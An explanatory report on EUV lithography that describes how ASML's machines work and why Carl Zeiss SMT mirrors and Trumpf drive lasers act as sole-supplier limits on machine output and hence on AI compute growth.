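# Carl Zeiss SMT optics and Trumpf lasers as limits on new EUV lithography machines and AI compute

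## How EUV machines are built and why AI chips depend on them

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints very fine patterns on computer chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, close to the X-ray range. Chipmakers use it for the most advanced processors and memory, including the chips that train and run large AI models. Only one company, ASML of Veldhoven in the Netherlands, builds the machines. ASML buys the mirrors from Carl Zeiss SMT and the laser that drives the light source from Trumpf. Both suppliers are German, and neither has a rival in its part of the machine. The growth of the world's AI computing power, or compute, therefore depends partly on how much these two companies can deliver.

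A chip consists of many patterned layers on a disc of silicon, the wafer. For each layer the chipmaker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, develops the film and etches the pattern into the material underneath. The whole journey from bare wafer to finished chips involves hundreds of steps and can last six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. How fine a pattern the light can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

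CD = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest printable feature, or critical dimension (CD), equals k₁ × λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics gather and focus, and k₁ covers the other factors engineers can tune in the process. The best older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, giving a λ/NA of 143 nanometres. The two generations of EUV machines, Low-NA and High-NA, have apertures of 0.33 and 0.55, which bring the ratio down to 41 and 25 nanometres. ASML's product page *EUV lithography systems* lists resolutions of 13 and 8 nanometres for the two, which puts k₁ at about a third. With the same k₁, a DUV machine could print features no smaller than roughly 46 nanometres. Engineers can lower k₁ a little further, but to print even smaller features they have to split one layer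 over several exposures, a technique called multiple patterning.

### The path of the light

Most materials absorb EUV light, so a lens would absorb the beam rather than focus it. EUV machines instead use mirrors inside a vacuum chamber, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*.

To make EUV light, a generator fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, each about 20 micrometres wide, at 70 metres per second. ASML itself makes several of the generator's critical modules in San Diego, as it describes in *Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing*. The drive laser, Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser, first hits each droplet with a weak pulse that flattens it into a disc, which gives the main pulse a larger target. The main pulse turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms lose up to 13 of their electrons. ASML puts the temperature at about 500,000 kelvin.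 Only about 5 percent of the laser energy leaves the source as usable EUV light, and the rest turns into heat and fast-moving ions, according to figures in the online reference work *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*.

The plasma emits light in all directions, and the collector beside it, a Zeiss mirror shaped like the inside of a headlight, gathers the light and sends it on. The plasma's surroundings also contain flying tin debris. A stream of gas captures stray fragments, but the mirror still degrades in use. A source typically runs for well over a year before technicians have to swap the collector for a clean one, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

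The beam next reaches the illuminator, a group of Zeiss mirrors that shapes it and directs it onto the mask. Low-NA machines have four of these mirrors and High-NA machines have three. Zeiss removed the fourth mirror to lose less light, but the beam then had to enter at a nearly horizontal angle, so ASML had to rotate the whole source by about 28 degrees. This small example suggests why nobody can order the optics elsewhere as a standard part, because a change in one assembly forces changes in the assemblies around it.

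The mask carries the pattern of one layer and reflects the light into the projection optics, which shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. In the Low-NA design that ASML (2009) presented, six projection mirrors, also from Zeiss, shrink the image fourfold. The mask and wafer move in sync during the exposure, so the mask has to travel four times as fast as the wafer. The machine has two wafer stages, so it can measure the next wafer on one while it exposes the current wafer on the other.

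In a Low-NA machine, light travels from the plasma to the wafer by way of twelve reflecting surfaces: the collector, four illuminator mirrors, the mask and six projection mirrors. Each absorbs some of the light, and the losses multiply. According to a calculation in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, an older trade article, printing 100 wafers an hour takes about 0.55 watts at the wafer, which requires more than 200 watts from the source. Less than 0.3 percent of the light therefore reaches the wafer. Laser power and mirror quality together determine how fast the machine can print wafers. The current Low-NA model, the NXE:3800E, processes 220 wafers an hour, and the High-NA EXE:5200B processes 175.

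### What ASML does itself

Around 80 percent of ASML's bill of materials comes from outside the company, and some 900 companies supply parts and modules for its products. ASML calls itself an architect and integrator. It designs the whole machine, writes the control software and builds some of the modules. ASML makes the "top module", which holds and moves the mask, in Wilton, Connecticut. A plant in Berlin makes the clamps and tables that hold the wafer, according to PolicyRisk's company profile *ASML Holding*. ASML assembles the modules into complete machines in Veldhoven, and its engineers install, maintain and upgrade the machines in customers' factories.

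ASML does more than assemble EUV machines. It spent over €6 billion and 17 years on EUV research and bought Cymer, a light-source company, to speed up the work. In an interview for World of Photonics' *EUV technology on a steep growth curve*, Zeiss researcher Peter Kürz credited ASML with turning the laser-and-tin process into a series product.

Many of the parts ASML buys for EUV machines come from a sole supplier, meaning that only one company delivers the part and ASML has qualified no other. This is because EUV components are so specialised that a second source would rarely pay. ASML names Carl Zeiss SMT as its sole supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors, under an exclusive arrangement, and states that Zeiss's production capacity limits how many lithography systems ASML can produce. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* (2019) identified Trumpf as the sole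 supplier of the drive laser, though this statement is older and comes from the trade press rather than from ASML. Nothing suggests that Trumpf has lost this position since. In October 2025, ASML gave Trumpf an award for a new laser that will power the next generation of EUV machines (Photonics Online, 2025).

### Which parts of an AI accelerator need EUV

An AI accelerator is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does the heavy arithmetic for AI models. Fast memory sits beside it in the same package. The processor and the memory depend on EUV to different degrees.

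The processor is a logic chip. EUV machines print only its densest layers, and DUV machines print the others. ASML offers Low-NA EUV machines for the 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometre chip generations, or nodes, though as Laser Focus World pointed out, these names no longer correspond to the resolution of the optics. In *The Future Of EUV*, a 2026 trade-press article, Malik writes that all nodes below 7 nanometres require EUV, and treats EUV capacity as a standing limit on the construction of AI data centres. This is a fair description of how the leading factories work, but multiple patterning with DUV can replace some EUV exposures, although it requires more masks and process steps and lowers yield.

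The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips, the type used as working memory in ordinary computers. HBM depends only partly on EUV, but the dependence is growing. DRAM makers use EUV machines for leading-edge generations, and ASML says a lower cost per exposure led them to adopt EUV more widely in 2025. ASML expects their spending on EUV lithography to grow by 15 to 25 percent a year between 2025 and 2030, compared with 10 to 20 percent for advanced logic. ASML sells the machines, so it has an interest in this forecast. Its total sales to memory makers fell by €0.2 billion in 2025, though it expects them to rise significantly in 2026. EUV machines have few buyers, and heise online's *EUV Lithography* mentions TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron.

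Other parts of an AI system do not need EUV. Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory, involves much coarser patterns, and ASML's new machine for it, the XT:260, uses 365-nanometre light from a mercury lamp. Power electronics and sensors also come from mature production lines. Neither processors nor packaging can make up for a shortage of the other, and EUV is only one of several bottlenecks. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration at these bottlenecks with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage market shares. US authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. HBM, with three suppliers, scores 4,174 and advanced packaging 8,100. Leading-edge lithography has a single seller and therefore scores the maximum, 10,000.

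### New machines and installed machines

That single seller is ASML. Canon and Nikon compete with it in DUV machines, but no other company makes EUV machines. In 2025 ASML recorded sales of 327 lithography systems, of which 48 were EUV machines (44 Low-NA and 4 High-NA). It recorded 44 EUV sales in 2024. The number of machines that left the factory each year may differ somewhat, because ASML ships some before final testing and typically records a sale only once the customer has formally accepted the machine.

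Akimitsu also argues that a monopoly over such an input threatens the AI economy less through its price, which is a small share of the cost of the final product, than through the loss of the input itself. For EUV it matters a great deal which loss one has in mind. The machines that ASML delivers in a year are a flow, and they add capacity. The installed base, meaning all EUV machines already working in chip factories, is a stock, and it produces today's chips. A simple product describes what the stock can do:

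wafer exposures per year = installed machines × wafers per hour × hours in operation

A wafer passes through the machine at least once for every EUV layer, so exposures outnumber finished wafers. New deliveries raise the first factor. Field upgrades can raise the second by adding new hardware or software that lets installed machines process more wafers. The third depends on maintenance and spare parts.

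If deliveries of new machines ended tomorrow, none of the three factors would fall immediately. Existing machines would keep running, so chip production would continue at roughly its present level but would not grow. The number of machines in place is large compared with annual deliveries. Laser Focus World counted 44 machines in the field in August 2019. Adding the 92 that ASML recognised in 2024 and 2025 gives 136, not counting deliveries in the four years between. The output of 2025 was therefore well under a third of the machines in place.

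This division is not strict. Installed machines still depend on the same suppliers, most visibly for collectors, so a long stop at Zeiss would eventually affect them too. Losing growth is also serious when demand is climbing. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Even so, it warned in October 2026 that it could not keep up with AI orders, according to the headline of Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026).

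Three separate questions follow.

Can anyone replace Zeiss or Trumpf, and how many years would that take?

If Carl Zeiss SMT or Trumpf stopped delivering, how long ASML could keep finishing new machines would depend on two things. The first is the build cycle, the time ASML takes to assemble and test one machine, because a machine that already has its optics and laser can still ship. The second is buffer stock, the spare parts and finished module sets (the optics or laser assemblies for one machine) that ASML, its suppliers or its customers hold in reserve.

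How soon after that factories would produce fewer AI chips than they do now depends on how long the installed machines keep running and how much more output chipmakers can get from them. A wafer can spend up to six months in production, so even a fault in an installed machine may take months to affect the supply of finished chips.

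## Carl Zeiss SMT: why no other company makes the optics

Carl Zeiss SMT is the semiconductor division of the German optics group Zeiss. It makes the EUV optics at two sites in Germany, Oberkochen and Wetzlar. Zeiss delivered its first series-built EUV optics to ASML in 2012 and has supplied more than 300 sets, according to Zeiss's company history. No other company has supplied the optics for an EUV machine in commercial chip production.

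### How a mirror reflects EUV light

Polished metal reflects visible light well because light behaves very differently in metal than in air. At 13.5 nanometres, the wavelength of EUV light, this difference almost vanishes because every material has a refractive index close to 1, the value for a vacuum. Light that hits a surface head-on mostly enters the material, which absorbs it, and a single surface reflects well under 1 percent of it.

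EUV mirrors therefore carry a coating of alternating molybdenum and silicon layers. Each boundary between the two materials reflects a little light, and if the layers have the right thickness, these weak reflections leave the mirror in step and add up to a strong one. Light that penetrates one pair of layers deeper travels an extra distance of twice the pair's thickness, d. The waves stay in step when this detour equals one wavelength:

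2d ≈ λ

For EUV light this gives a pair thickness of about 6.75 nanometres, or slightly more after correcting for refraction in the layers. *The refined EUV mask model* (2019) used a coating of the same type, with 40 identical pairs, each about 7 nanometres thick. A mirror with 40 to 50 pairs reflects about 70 percent of light at 13.5 nanometres, which is why the industry chose that wavelength (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography*, 2026). More pairs would add little, because hardly any light gets that deep. The mirror absorbs the rest of the light and heats up.

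The coating must be applied very precisely. Migura (2019), in *Optics for EUV Lithography*, reported that Zeiss's mirrors have a reflectivity above 67 percent and that Zeiss controls layer thickness to within 0.2 percent. On a 7-nanometre pair, 0.2 percent is 0.014 nanometres, less than a tenth of the width of a silicon atom, so the figure has to be an average over many atoms. The two materials also mix where they touch, which reduces reflectivity. *Analysis of periodic Mo/Si multilayers* (2012) found a mixed layer 0.8 to 0.9 nanometres thick at each boundary. With two boundaries per pair, roughly a quarter of a 7-nanometre pair would be a mixture of molybdenum and silicon.

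The coating also works only over a narrow range of angles, about 11 degrees either way. This became a problem for High-NA, because a larger aperture means wider cones of light. Zeiss's High-NA optics therefore shrink the pattern fourfold in one direction and eightfold in the other, which keeps the angles at the mask small, and pass the light through an opening in the middle of the last mirrors (Kaumanns, Neumann and colleagues, 2024, *Status and outlook of EUV optics at ZEISS*). The eightfold reduction halves the area each exposure covers. Chipmakers have to lay out their High-NA masks for this format, so a rival would need to match Zeiss's optical design as well as its mirrors.

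### How Zeiss makes and measures a mirror

Zeiss grinds a blank into shape, polishes it, corrects it with an ion beam and coats it (Graeupner, 2021, *High-NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step*). The blank is made of glass or glass-ceramic that hardly expands when it warms up, since heat from the absorbed light would otherwise bend the mirror. A computer-controlled machine polishes the surface, and the ion beam then removes atoms from the spots that are still too high. After each pass, Zeiss measures the surface and decides where to remove material next. A High-NA mirror goes through several such loops (Bihr, 2022). Finally, silicon and molybdenum vapour settles on the surface in layers a few atoms thick, with more than 100 layers on a High-NA mirror, according to ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV* (2024).

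Zeiss tracks three kinds of surface error. Errors in the overall shape distort the image. Medium-scale roughness scatters stray light across the pattern, and fine roughness throws light out of the beam altogether. Migura listed the values for successive generations of optics, in picometres (thousandths of a nanometre) and as root mean square, a type of average:

| Optics | Aperture | Shape error | Medium-scale roughness | Fine roughness |
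|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro Exposure Tool (research) | 0.30 | 350 | 250 | 300 |
| Alpha Demo Tool (prototype) | 0.25 | 250 | 200 | 250 |
| Starlith 3100 (pre-production) | 0.25 | 140 | 130 | 150 |
| Starlith 3300 and 3400 (series) | 0.33 | under 50 | under 80 | under 100 |

If a mirror 450 millimetres wide were the size of Germany, an error of 50 picometres would be a bump a tenth of a millimetre high. Light travels to the mirror's surface and back, so a bump of height h changes its path by 2h. If the errors of the six projection mirrors are independent, they add up to about √6 × 2h. A common rule in optics is that the total must stay below a fourteenth of the wavelength, here about 1 nanometre, for an image close to the theoretical limit. That would allow an error of about 200 picometres per mirror. With 50 picometres per mirror, the total is about 0.25 nanometres, well below what the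 rule allows. Chipmakers need the margin because they print close to the resolution limit and have to align the layers very precisely. *Optics for EUV Lithography* (Migura, 2018) reports that the patterns of different Low-NA machines matched to within 1.2 nanometres.

Polishers can correct only the errors they can measure, so measurement limits the quality of the mirrors. Zeiss uses interferometry, which compares light reflected from the mirror with a reference beam. According to Migura's 2018 talk, results varied by about 10 picometres under the same conditions (repeatability) and about 20 under changed conditions (reproducibility). The large High-NA mirrors required a new 150-tonne measuring machine, which works in a vacuum so that moving air cannot disturb the beams. Kürz, the Zeiss researcher, said that no such measurement technology had existed and that Zeiss developed it with ASML.

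A good prototype mirror from a newcomer would not show that the company could produce such mirrors reliably. In 2007 Lowish, of Zeiss's lithography optics division, reported a mirror with a shape error of 40 picometres. According to Migura's list, the pre-production optics that followed around 2010 still had errors of 140 picometres, and only the series optics of 2012 got below 50. The two presentations may not define shape error in exactly the same way, but the gap suggests that Zeiss took about five years to get from a record mirror to reliable production at that level.

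### Parts, weight and production time

Besides making the mirrors, Zeiss glues each projection mirror into a mount, tests how the assembly moves, fits it into a frame, adds sensors and aligns the whole set. The mounts have to hold the mirrors very still, and Kaumanns and colleagues put the tilt control of the High-NA mirrors at better than 0.1 nanoradians. If a laser on Earth were aimed at the Moon that steadily, its spot would move by no more than about 4 centimetres.

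The Low-NA illuminator has 15,000 parts and weighs 1.5 tonnes, according to ZEISS's *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025). The High-NA illuminator has 25,000 parts and weighs 6 tonnes, and the High-NA projection optics add 40,000 parts and 12 tonnes. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports that the High-NA projection optics weigh about seven times as much as the Low-NA ones, which would put the latter at around 1.7 tonnes. A single High-NA mirror weighs several hundred kilograms, about ten times as much as a Low-NA mirror, and Zeiss works on it for months. Extra floor space, such as the new buildings in Oberkochen, lets Zeiss make more mirrors at once but does not shorten the time each one takes.

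Even an experienced maker needs years to introduce a new type of optics, as High-NA shows. Zeiss was already constructing buildings for it in October 2017. By June 2019 the design was final and mirror production had begun. The first mirrors met their final specification three years later. Zeiss shipped the first projection optics to ASML in July 2023, four years after mirror production began and nearly six years after construction was under way. Zeiss had been making Low-NA optics in series throughout, and by June 2024 it had shipped more than 280 sets of those and five of High-NA.

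### What slightly worse mirrors would cost

Small losses in reflectivity matter because light in a Low-NA machine has to survive twelve reflections. If every surface reflects a fraction R of the light, the fraction T that remains after N reflections is

T = Rᴺ

At 70 percent reflectivity, twelve reflections leave 1.4 percent of the light (0.70¹²). *High-NA In-Line Projector for EUV Lithography* (2025) gets the same result for a different design with twelve reflections. At 65 percent reflectivity, only 0.57 percent is left, so the wafer would receive 41 percent as much light as at 70 percent. Even at 69 percent, it would receive 16 percent less light than at 70 percent.

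The example slightly overstates the damage that a second optics supplier could do, because Zeiss does not make the mask and a replacement supplier would provide only eleven of the twelve surfaces. If the mask still reflected 70 percent, the machine would deliver 44 percent as much light to the wafer as one with Zeiss optics. Real machines also lose light in other ways, such as to the dark parts of the mask, so less than 1.4 percent reaches the wafer even with Zeiss optics. These losses take the same proportion of light in both machines and leave the ratio unchanged.

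With 41 percent of the light, each exposure takes about two and a half times as long. If a Low-NA machine spent all its time on exposure, its output would fall from 220 wafers an hour to about 90. The actual drop would be smaller, because the machine also spends time moving and swapping wafers. A light source with 2.4 times the power could make up the difference. Commercial sources now exceed 400 watts, according to Es'kin and colleagues, so the machine would need nearly 1,000 watts, and its mirrors would have to withstand more heat.

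Fine roughness alone can produce such a mirror. A rough surface scatters away approximately (4πσ/λ)² of the light, where σ is the roughness and λ is the wavelength. This share is 0.9 percent at 100 picometres, the limit for Zeiss's series optics. At 300 picometres, the value for the Micro Exposure Tool, it is nearly 8 percent, which would reduce a reflectivity of 70 percent to about 65. A company that made mirrors as smooth as Zeiss's first EUV optics would therefore have roughly the weaker machine in the example.

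A slow machine can still print chips, and a buyer without access to ASML's machines might accept one, which matters for Chinese work on EUV optics. ASML's current customers would find it a poor substitute. Errors in a mirror's shape are worse than a lack of light, because more power or time cannot sharpen a distorted image.

Lower mirror reflectivity would reduce the light less in designs with fewer reflections. With two mirrors in the illuminator and two in the projection optics, mirrors that reflect 65 percent of the light would deliver 74 percent as much as mirrors that reflect 70 percent. Es'kin and colleagues simulated projection optics in which light reflects only twice between mask and wafer. Nobody has built such a machine, and its mirrors would not fit into the machines that ASML sells.

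### Nikon, Canon and the American optics makers

Other companies besides Zeiss have made EUV optics. Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan in the 1980s. In the 2000s Nikon and Canon, the two Japanese makers of lithography machines, both built EUV test machines with their own optics. Nikon's EUV1 had six projection mirrors and the same aperture as ASML's prototype of the time, and Canon built a two-mirror tool that exposed a much smaller area. Neither company turned its test machine into a product. Nikon concentrated on DUV machines, and Canon later invested in nanoimprint, which stamps patterns instead of projecting them.

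Much of the early US knowledge of EUV optics came from government laboratories. Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley worked with Zeiss on the Micro Exposure Tool from 1999, so some of their expertise went into Zeiss's programme. The Californian company Tinsley polished mirrors for an American EUV test machine. ASML acquired Tinsley in 2001 when it bought the lithography company Silicon Valley Group, but the US government approved the purchase on the understanding that ASML would sell Tinsley.

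Zygo, another American company, came closest to Zeiss's precision. It built the projection optics for a research tool of the chip industry consortium SEMATECH, and Zeiss built the tool's illuminator (Cummings, 2013). The optics had a numerical aperture of 0.5, close to that of High-NA machines. In *Projection optics for EUVL micro-field exposure tools with 0.5 NA*, Bajuk, Kennon and colleagues (2014) measured the mirrors with a reproducibility of 16 picometres, about as good as the figure Zeiss gave four years later. But Cummings noted that the second of the two mirrors had taken more effort to measure well.

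The tool's task was much easier than that of a production machine. According to Laser Focus World's *High-NA EUV optics are on their way*, it had two projection mirrors and a field of 20 by 300 micrometres. A Low-NA machine scans a field of 26 by 33 millimetres. The tool's specification allowed a total wavefront error of just under 1 nanometre, about four times the 0.25 nanometres estimated above for Zeiss's series optics. Zygo showed that a second company could polish and measure EUV mirrors, but it did not have to produce large six-mirror sets every week.

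None of these companies became a second source, most likely because they had nobody to sell to. Nikon and Canon designed optics for their own machines and had no use for them once they gave up on EUV. The American optics makers had no domestic manufacturer of EUV machines to supply. The only remaining customer was ASML, which had worked with Zeiss under framework agreements since 1997.

### The ties between ASML and Zeiss

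ASML bought 24.9 percent of Carl Zeiss SMT's holding company in June 2017, while Carl Zeiss AG, the group's parent company, kept control. ASML and Zeiss describe their relationship as "two companies, one business". ASML is the only customer for Zeiss's lithography optics, and Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of them.

ASML's purchases from Zeiss SMT rose from €3.33 billion in 2023 to €3.95 billion in 2024 and €4.41 billion in 2025. These sums include optics for DUV machines, so ASML spent less than this on EUV optics. The 2025 purchases equal nearly 90 percent of the holding company's sales of about €5 billion, so Zeiss SMT would lose most of its business without ASML.

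The prices of the optics depend on how well ASML and Zeiss SMT do each year. Under a 2021 framework agreement, each company has a say in some of the other's investments and in the specifications of the optics. If Zeiss SMT's cash flow falls below an agreed floor, ASML can top it up by paying early for future deliveries. ASML also lends Zeiss money for investments when Zeiss's spending on new capacity exceeds a set threshold. Since May 2025 these loans have been interest-free, with expected terms of 7 or 15 years and no repayments in the first three years. After that, the instalments rise and fall with Zeiss's revenue.

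At the end of 2025, ASML had €1.91 billion in outstanding loans to Zeiss SMT, up from €1.44 billion a year earlier, and had made €1.19 billion in advance payments. In return, ASML gets about a quarter of the profit. Its share of Zeiss SMT's 2025 net income was €323 million before accounting corrections, and it received a dividend of €321 million. ASML therefore gets back part of what it pays for optics, which it would not if it bought them from an independent second supplier.

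Zeiss SMT is unlikely to stop supplying ASML for lack of money while ASML guarantees its cash flow, or to switch to another buyer, since it has none. But a fire, a cyberattack or a power shortage in Oberkochen could still interrupt production, and a loan would not quickly replace a damaged measuring machine.

If Zeiss ended the relationship or could not produce optics for a prolonged period, ASML warns in its *Annual Report 2025*, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business." Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to describe the worst case. This one is unusually specific, though, and it is plausible. Zeiss also supplies the lenses for ASML's DUV machines, so a long stop would end production of nearly all ASML's lithography systems. ASML could still service and upgrade machines that customers already owned for as long as spare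 parts lasted. That work brought in some €8 billion in 2025, about a quarter of sales.

### Which obstacles matter most

Several things keep competitors out, and they would not all be equally hard to remove.

Know-how takes the longest to build. Zeiss put about ten million working hours, or roughly 6,000 person-years, into developing High-NA, and it counts more than 2,000 patents and 1,200 partners behind the technology. A competitor could license patents or wait for them to expire, but much of the skill lies in knowing how a particular mirror responds to polishing, coating and mounting. Zeiss held its first EUV workshop in 1995 and delivered series-production optics 17 years later. In the late 1990s, experts in a SEMATECH survey still rated the optics as a potential showstopper for EUV. A newcomer would know that the problem can be solved and could avoid some dead ends, so it should need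 less than 17 years. Zeiss took four years from the first High-NA mirrors to the first delivery, which looks like an optimistic lower limit for a newcomer.

Nobody sells the measuring equipment, so a competitor would have to design and build its own before it could finish a single High-NA mirror. Low-NA mirrors are smaller and easier to measure, and Zygo's results suggest that an experienced optics company could solve the measurement problem.

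ASML is the only customer for EUV optics. A new supplier would have to persuade ASML, which profits from Zeiss's success and designs its machines around Zeiss's mirrors. Without a commitment from ASML, an investor would be paying for years of development with no assurance of a single order, so nobody starts. Anyone who did start could not finish quickly, because they would lack the know-how.

The exclusive arrangement between ASML and Zeiss constrains ASML's potential competitors more than ASML itself. A competitor could not order optics from Zeiss, so it would have to develop the mirrors along with the rest of the machine. ASML would have no other supplier even if the arrangement ended.

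Capital is probably the smallest obstacle. ASML's loans and advance payments to Zeiss total €3.1 billion. If a second supplier needed the same amount and spread it over 100 sets of optics, each set would cost an extra €31 million, against an average price of about €237 million for a Low-NA machine in 2025. The real cost would be higher because a new supplier would scrap more mirrors and work more slowly. ASML could afford the attempt, since it spent almost €6 billion on buying back its own shares in 2025, but the money would not make the mirrors arrive much sooner.

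### Whether a second competence exists

ASML says that in many cases it follows a principle of "single sourcing, dual competence". Its discussion of suppliers does not define the phrase, but it seems to mean that ASML buys a part from one company while making sure that somebody else also knows how to make it. For the optics, this would require another organisation that could take over from Zeiss soon enough to be useful.

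ASML is an obvious candidate to make the optics, though being able to specify and test EUV mirrors doesn't show that it could manufacture them. It helped develop the High-NA measuring machine and knows in detail what the optics have to do. It also owns the former Berliner Glas, an optics company that makes wafer clamps and tables for EUV machines. This subsidiary, now ASML Berlin, develops optics, mechanics and electronics and has been a contract manufacturer for ASML since the end of 2021, according to its audited accounts for 2025 (*Testatsexemplar*). Its experience with precision glass would help, but there is no sign that it polishes or coats EUV projection mirrors.

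Zeiss's second site is no substitute either. Two factories offer some protection against a local disaster if both can do the same work, but the High-NA measuring equipment is in Oberkochen. Both sites also belong to the same company, so a dispute, an export ban or a cyberattack on shared systems would stop both.

Outside the partnership, several organizations each have part of the knowledge. Zygo has made and measured small sets of EUV mirrors. The Fraunhofer IOF, a German research institute, shared the German president's innovation award with Zeiss and Trumpf in 2020 for its contribution to EUV. Nikon and Canon still make lithography lenses, though the engineers who built their EUV optics have had well over a decade to retire or move on. ASML could try to combine these skills, but none of these organizations has made full-size EUV optics in series or has the equipment to start, so Zeiss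 remains ASML's only supplier of the optics, with no other company able to replace it.

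## Trumpf: why no other company makes the drive laser

Trumpf, a family-owned maker of machine tools and industrial lasers in Ditzingen, near Stuttgart, builds the drive laser for every EUV machine that ASML sells. The drive laser is a carbon dioxide laser, a type that factories have long used to cut steel, whereas EUV mirrors have no close relative outside lithography. Trumpf's ordinary carbon dioxide lasers emit a steady beam of a few kilowatts. For EUV, Trumpf had to deliver 40 kilowatts in 50,000 pulses a second and hit a flying droplet of tin with each one. ASML still has no other supplier for the laser, though a second maker is easier to imagine than for the mirrors because two Japanese companies came fairly close to the same result in the 2010s.

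### From seed pulse to plasma

In the seed module, two small lasers emit pulses that average a few watts, and a first amplifier raises them to about 100 watts, according to Trumpf's *EUV drive laser*. Four large amplifiers then bring them to about 40 kilowatts. In each, a radio-frequency field energizes carbon dioxide gas, and a passing pulse makes the gas release this energy as more light of the same wavelength, 10.6 micrometres. Trumpf puts the total gain at more than 10,000-fold and the peak power at several megawatts.

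The laser averages 40 kilowatts and fires 50,000 pulses a second, so each pulse carries 0.8 joules. At a peak power of 4 megawatts, a pulse lasts 0.2 microseconds. A tin droplet arrives every 20 microseconds, so the laser emits no light about 99 percent of the time. A steady beam with the same average power would hit each droplet with a hundredth of the pulse's peak power.

Some of the light bounces off the tin and travels back towards the seed lasers. The amplifiers strengthen light in both directions, so even a faint reflection can grow until it drains the energy stored for the next pulse. Trumpf's seed module contains components that block these reflections. Burgbacher's *Three questions for the winner of the German Future Prize*, an interview for Trumpf's own website, describes the module as the key component of the whole laser.

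The pulse also has to reach the target point at the same instant as the tin droplet. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) explains that the droplet itself triggers the seed pulse to achieve this. The droplets are about 1.5 millimetres apart, and their position at the target varies by less than 2 micrometres. The laser stands on the floor below the EUV machine, and mirrors guide the beam up through the factory floor.

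The focused main pulse is wider than the tin droplet, so most of it would miss if a pre-pulse didn't flatten the droplet first. The pre-pulse also thins the tin, so the main pulse heats more of it at once and the plasma emits slower ions, which do less damage to the collector. The shape of Trumpf's pulses therefore affects how long a Zeiss mirror lasts. ASML's latest commercial sources repeat this sequence 60,000 times a second.

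### From the wall socket to the wafer

Very little of the electricity ends up as useful light. The table traces the power through a late-2010s machine that prints about 100 wafers an hour. The electricity figure comes from Laser Focus World, and the others come from Fomenkov and colleagues or are calculated from their numbers.

| Stage | Power | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the whole machine | about 1,000,000 W | |
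| Laser light | about 20,000 W | 2% |
| EUV light from the plasma | about 1,000 W | 5% |
| EUV light leaving the source | about 200 W | 20% |
| EUV light at the wafer | about 0.55 W | 0.3% |

About one part in two million of the electricity reaches the wafer as EUV light. The megawatt also powers the rest of the machine, so the laser wastes less than the first step suggests. At the plasma, 5 percent of the laser energy becomes EUV light, but only about 1 percent leaves the source, because the collector catches only part of the light and the protective hydrogen gas absorbs some more. *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* mistakenly gives 5 percent as the share that leaves the source.

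At these rates, every additional 100 watts of EUV light from the source requires about 10 more kilowatts of laser light. ASML can reduce that requirement only by converting laser light to EUV more efficiently.

### Twenty years of development

Trumpf entered the chip industry after Cymer, the light-source company that ASML later bought, came to it in Ditzingen looking for a company that could make a suitable carbon dioxide laser. Development began in 2005, according to Trumpf's *Semiconductor manufacturing*. Peter Leibinger, whose family owns Trumpf and who ran its laser business, said in Laser Focus World's *TRUMPF is riding the tiger* (2017) that he gave the project a 5 percent chance of commercial success. But he approved it because he wanted to loosen up a research team that had only worked for Trumpf's own cutting machines. Two or three years later, 15 to 20 people were working on the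 project and still did not know how realistic it was.

Trumpf now says it has collaborated with ASML for more than 20 years, according to *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech* (Kuo, 2026). This is slightly overstated, since Trumpf's partner for the first years was Cymer, and Leibinger dates the close relationship with ASML to its takeover of Cymer.

The first sources that Cymer installed at chipmakers, in late 2010, produced about 10 watts of EUV light, a twentieth of what mass production required. Their lasers had no seed. The amplifiers had a mirror at one end, and the tin droplet served as the mirror at the other. When a droplet crossed the focus, light began to bounce between the two and the stored energy came out in a burst. This design was simple and timed itself, but nobody could control the shape of the pulse, and stray reflections limited how much energy the amplifiers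 could store. Fomenkov and colleagues describe how later designs overcame these limits:

| Laser design | Period | Conversion to EUV light | EUV power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droplet acts as a mirror | 2010–2011 | 0.8% | 10 W |
| With seed pulse | 2011–2012 | 1% | 30 W |
| With seed pulse and pre-pulse | by 2013 | 2.5% | 50 W |
| Stronger seed and amplifiers | 2015–2016 | over 5% | 210 W |

EUV power rose 21-fold in about five years. The laser's power rose less than fourfold, from 8 kilowatts at the droplet to around 30 kilowatts at the exit of the laser, while conversion improved more than sixfold. Much of the progress therefore came from the shape and timing of the pulses rather than from higher laser power. A competitor with equally strong amplifiers would have only part of what makes the drive laser useful. But ASML's source engineers in San Diego hold much of the remaining knowledge, about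 how to shape the tin and when to hit it, and would still have it if Trumpf stopped delivering.

Trumpf had to wait a long time for a return. When it invested €70 million in a new EUV factory in 2015, it had already spent over ten years funding the technology, and Leibinger expected the investment to become profitable only around 2017, Electro Optics reported. Trumpf's EUV unit grew from 200 to 1,500 people within a decade, according to Link's *Cultuuromslag bij Trumpf met hulp van ASML en TNO werpt vruchten af* (2025), a Dutch trade magazine article.

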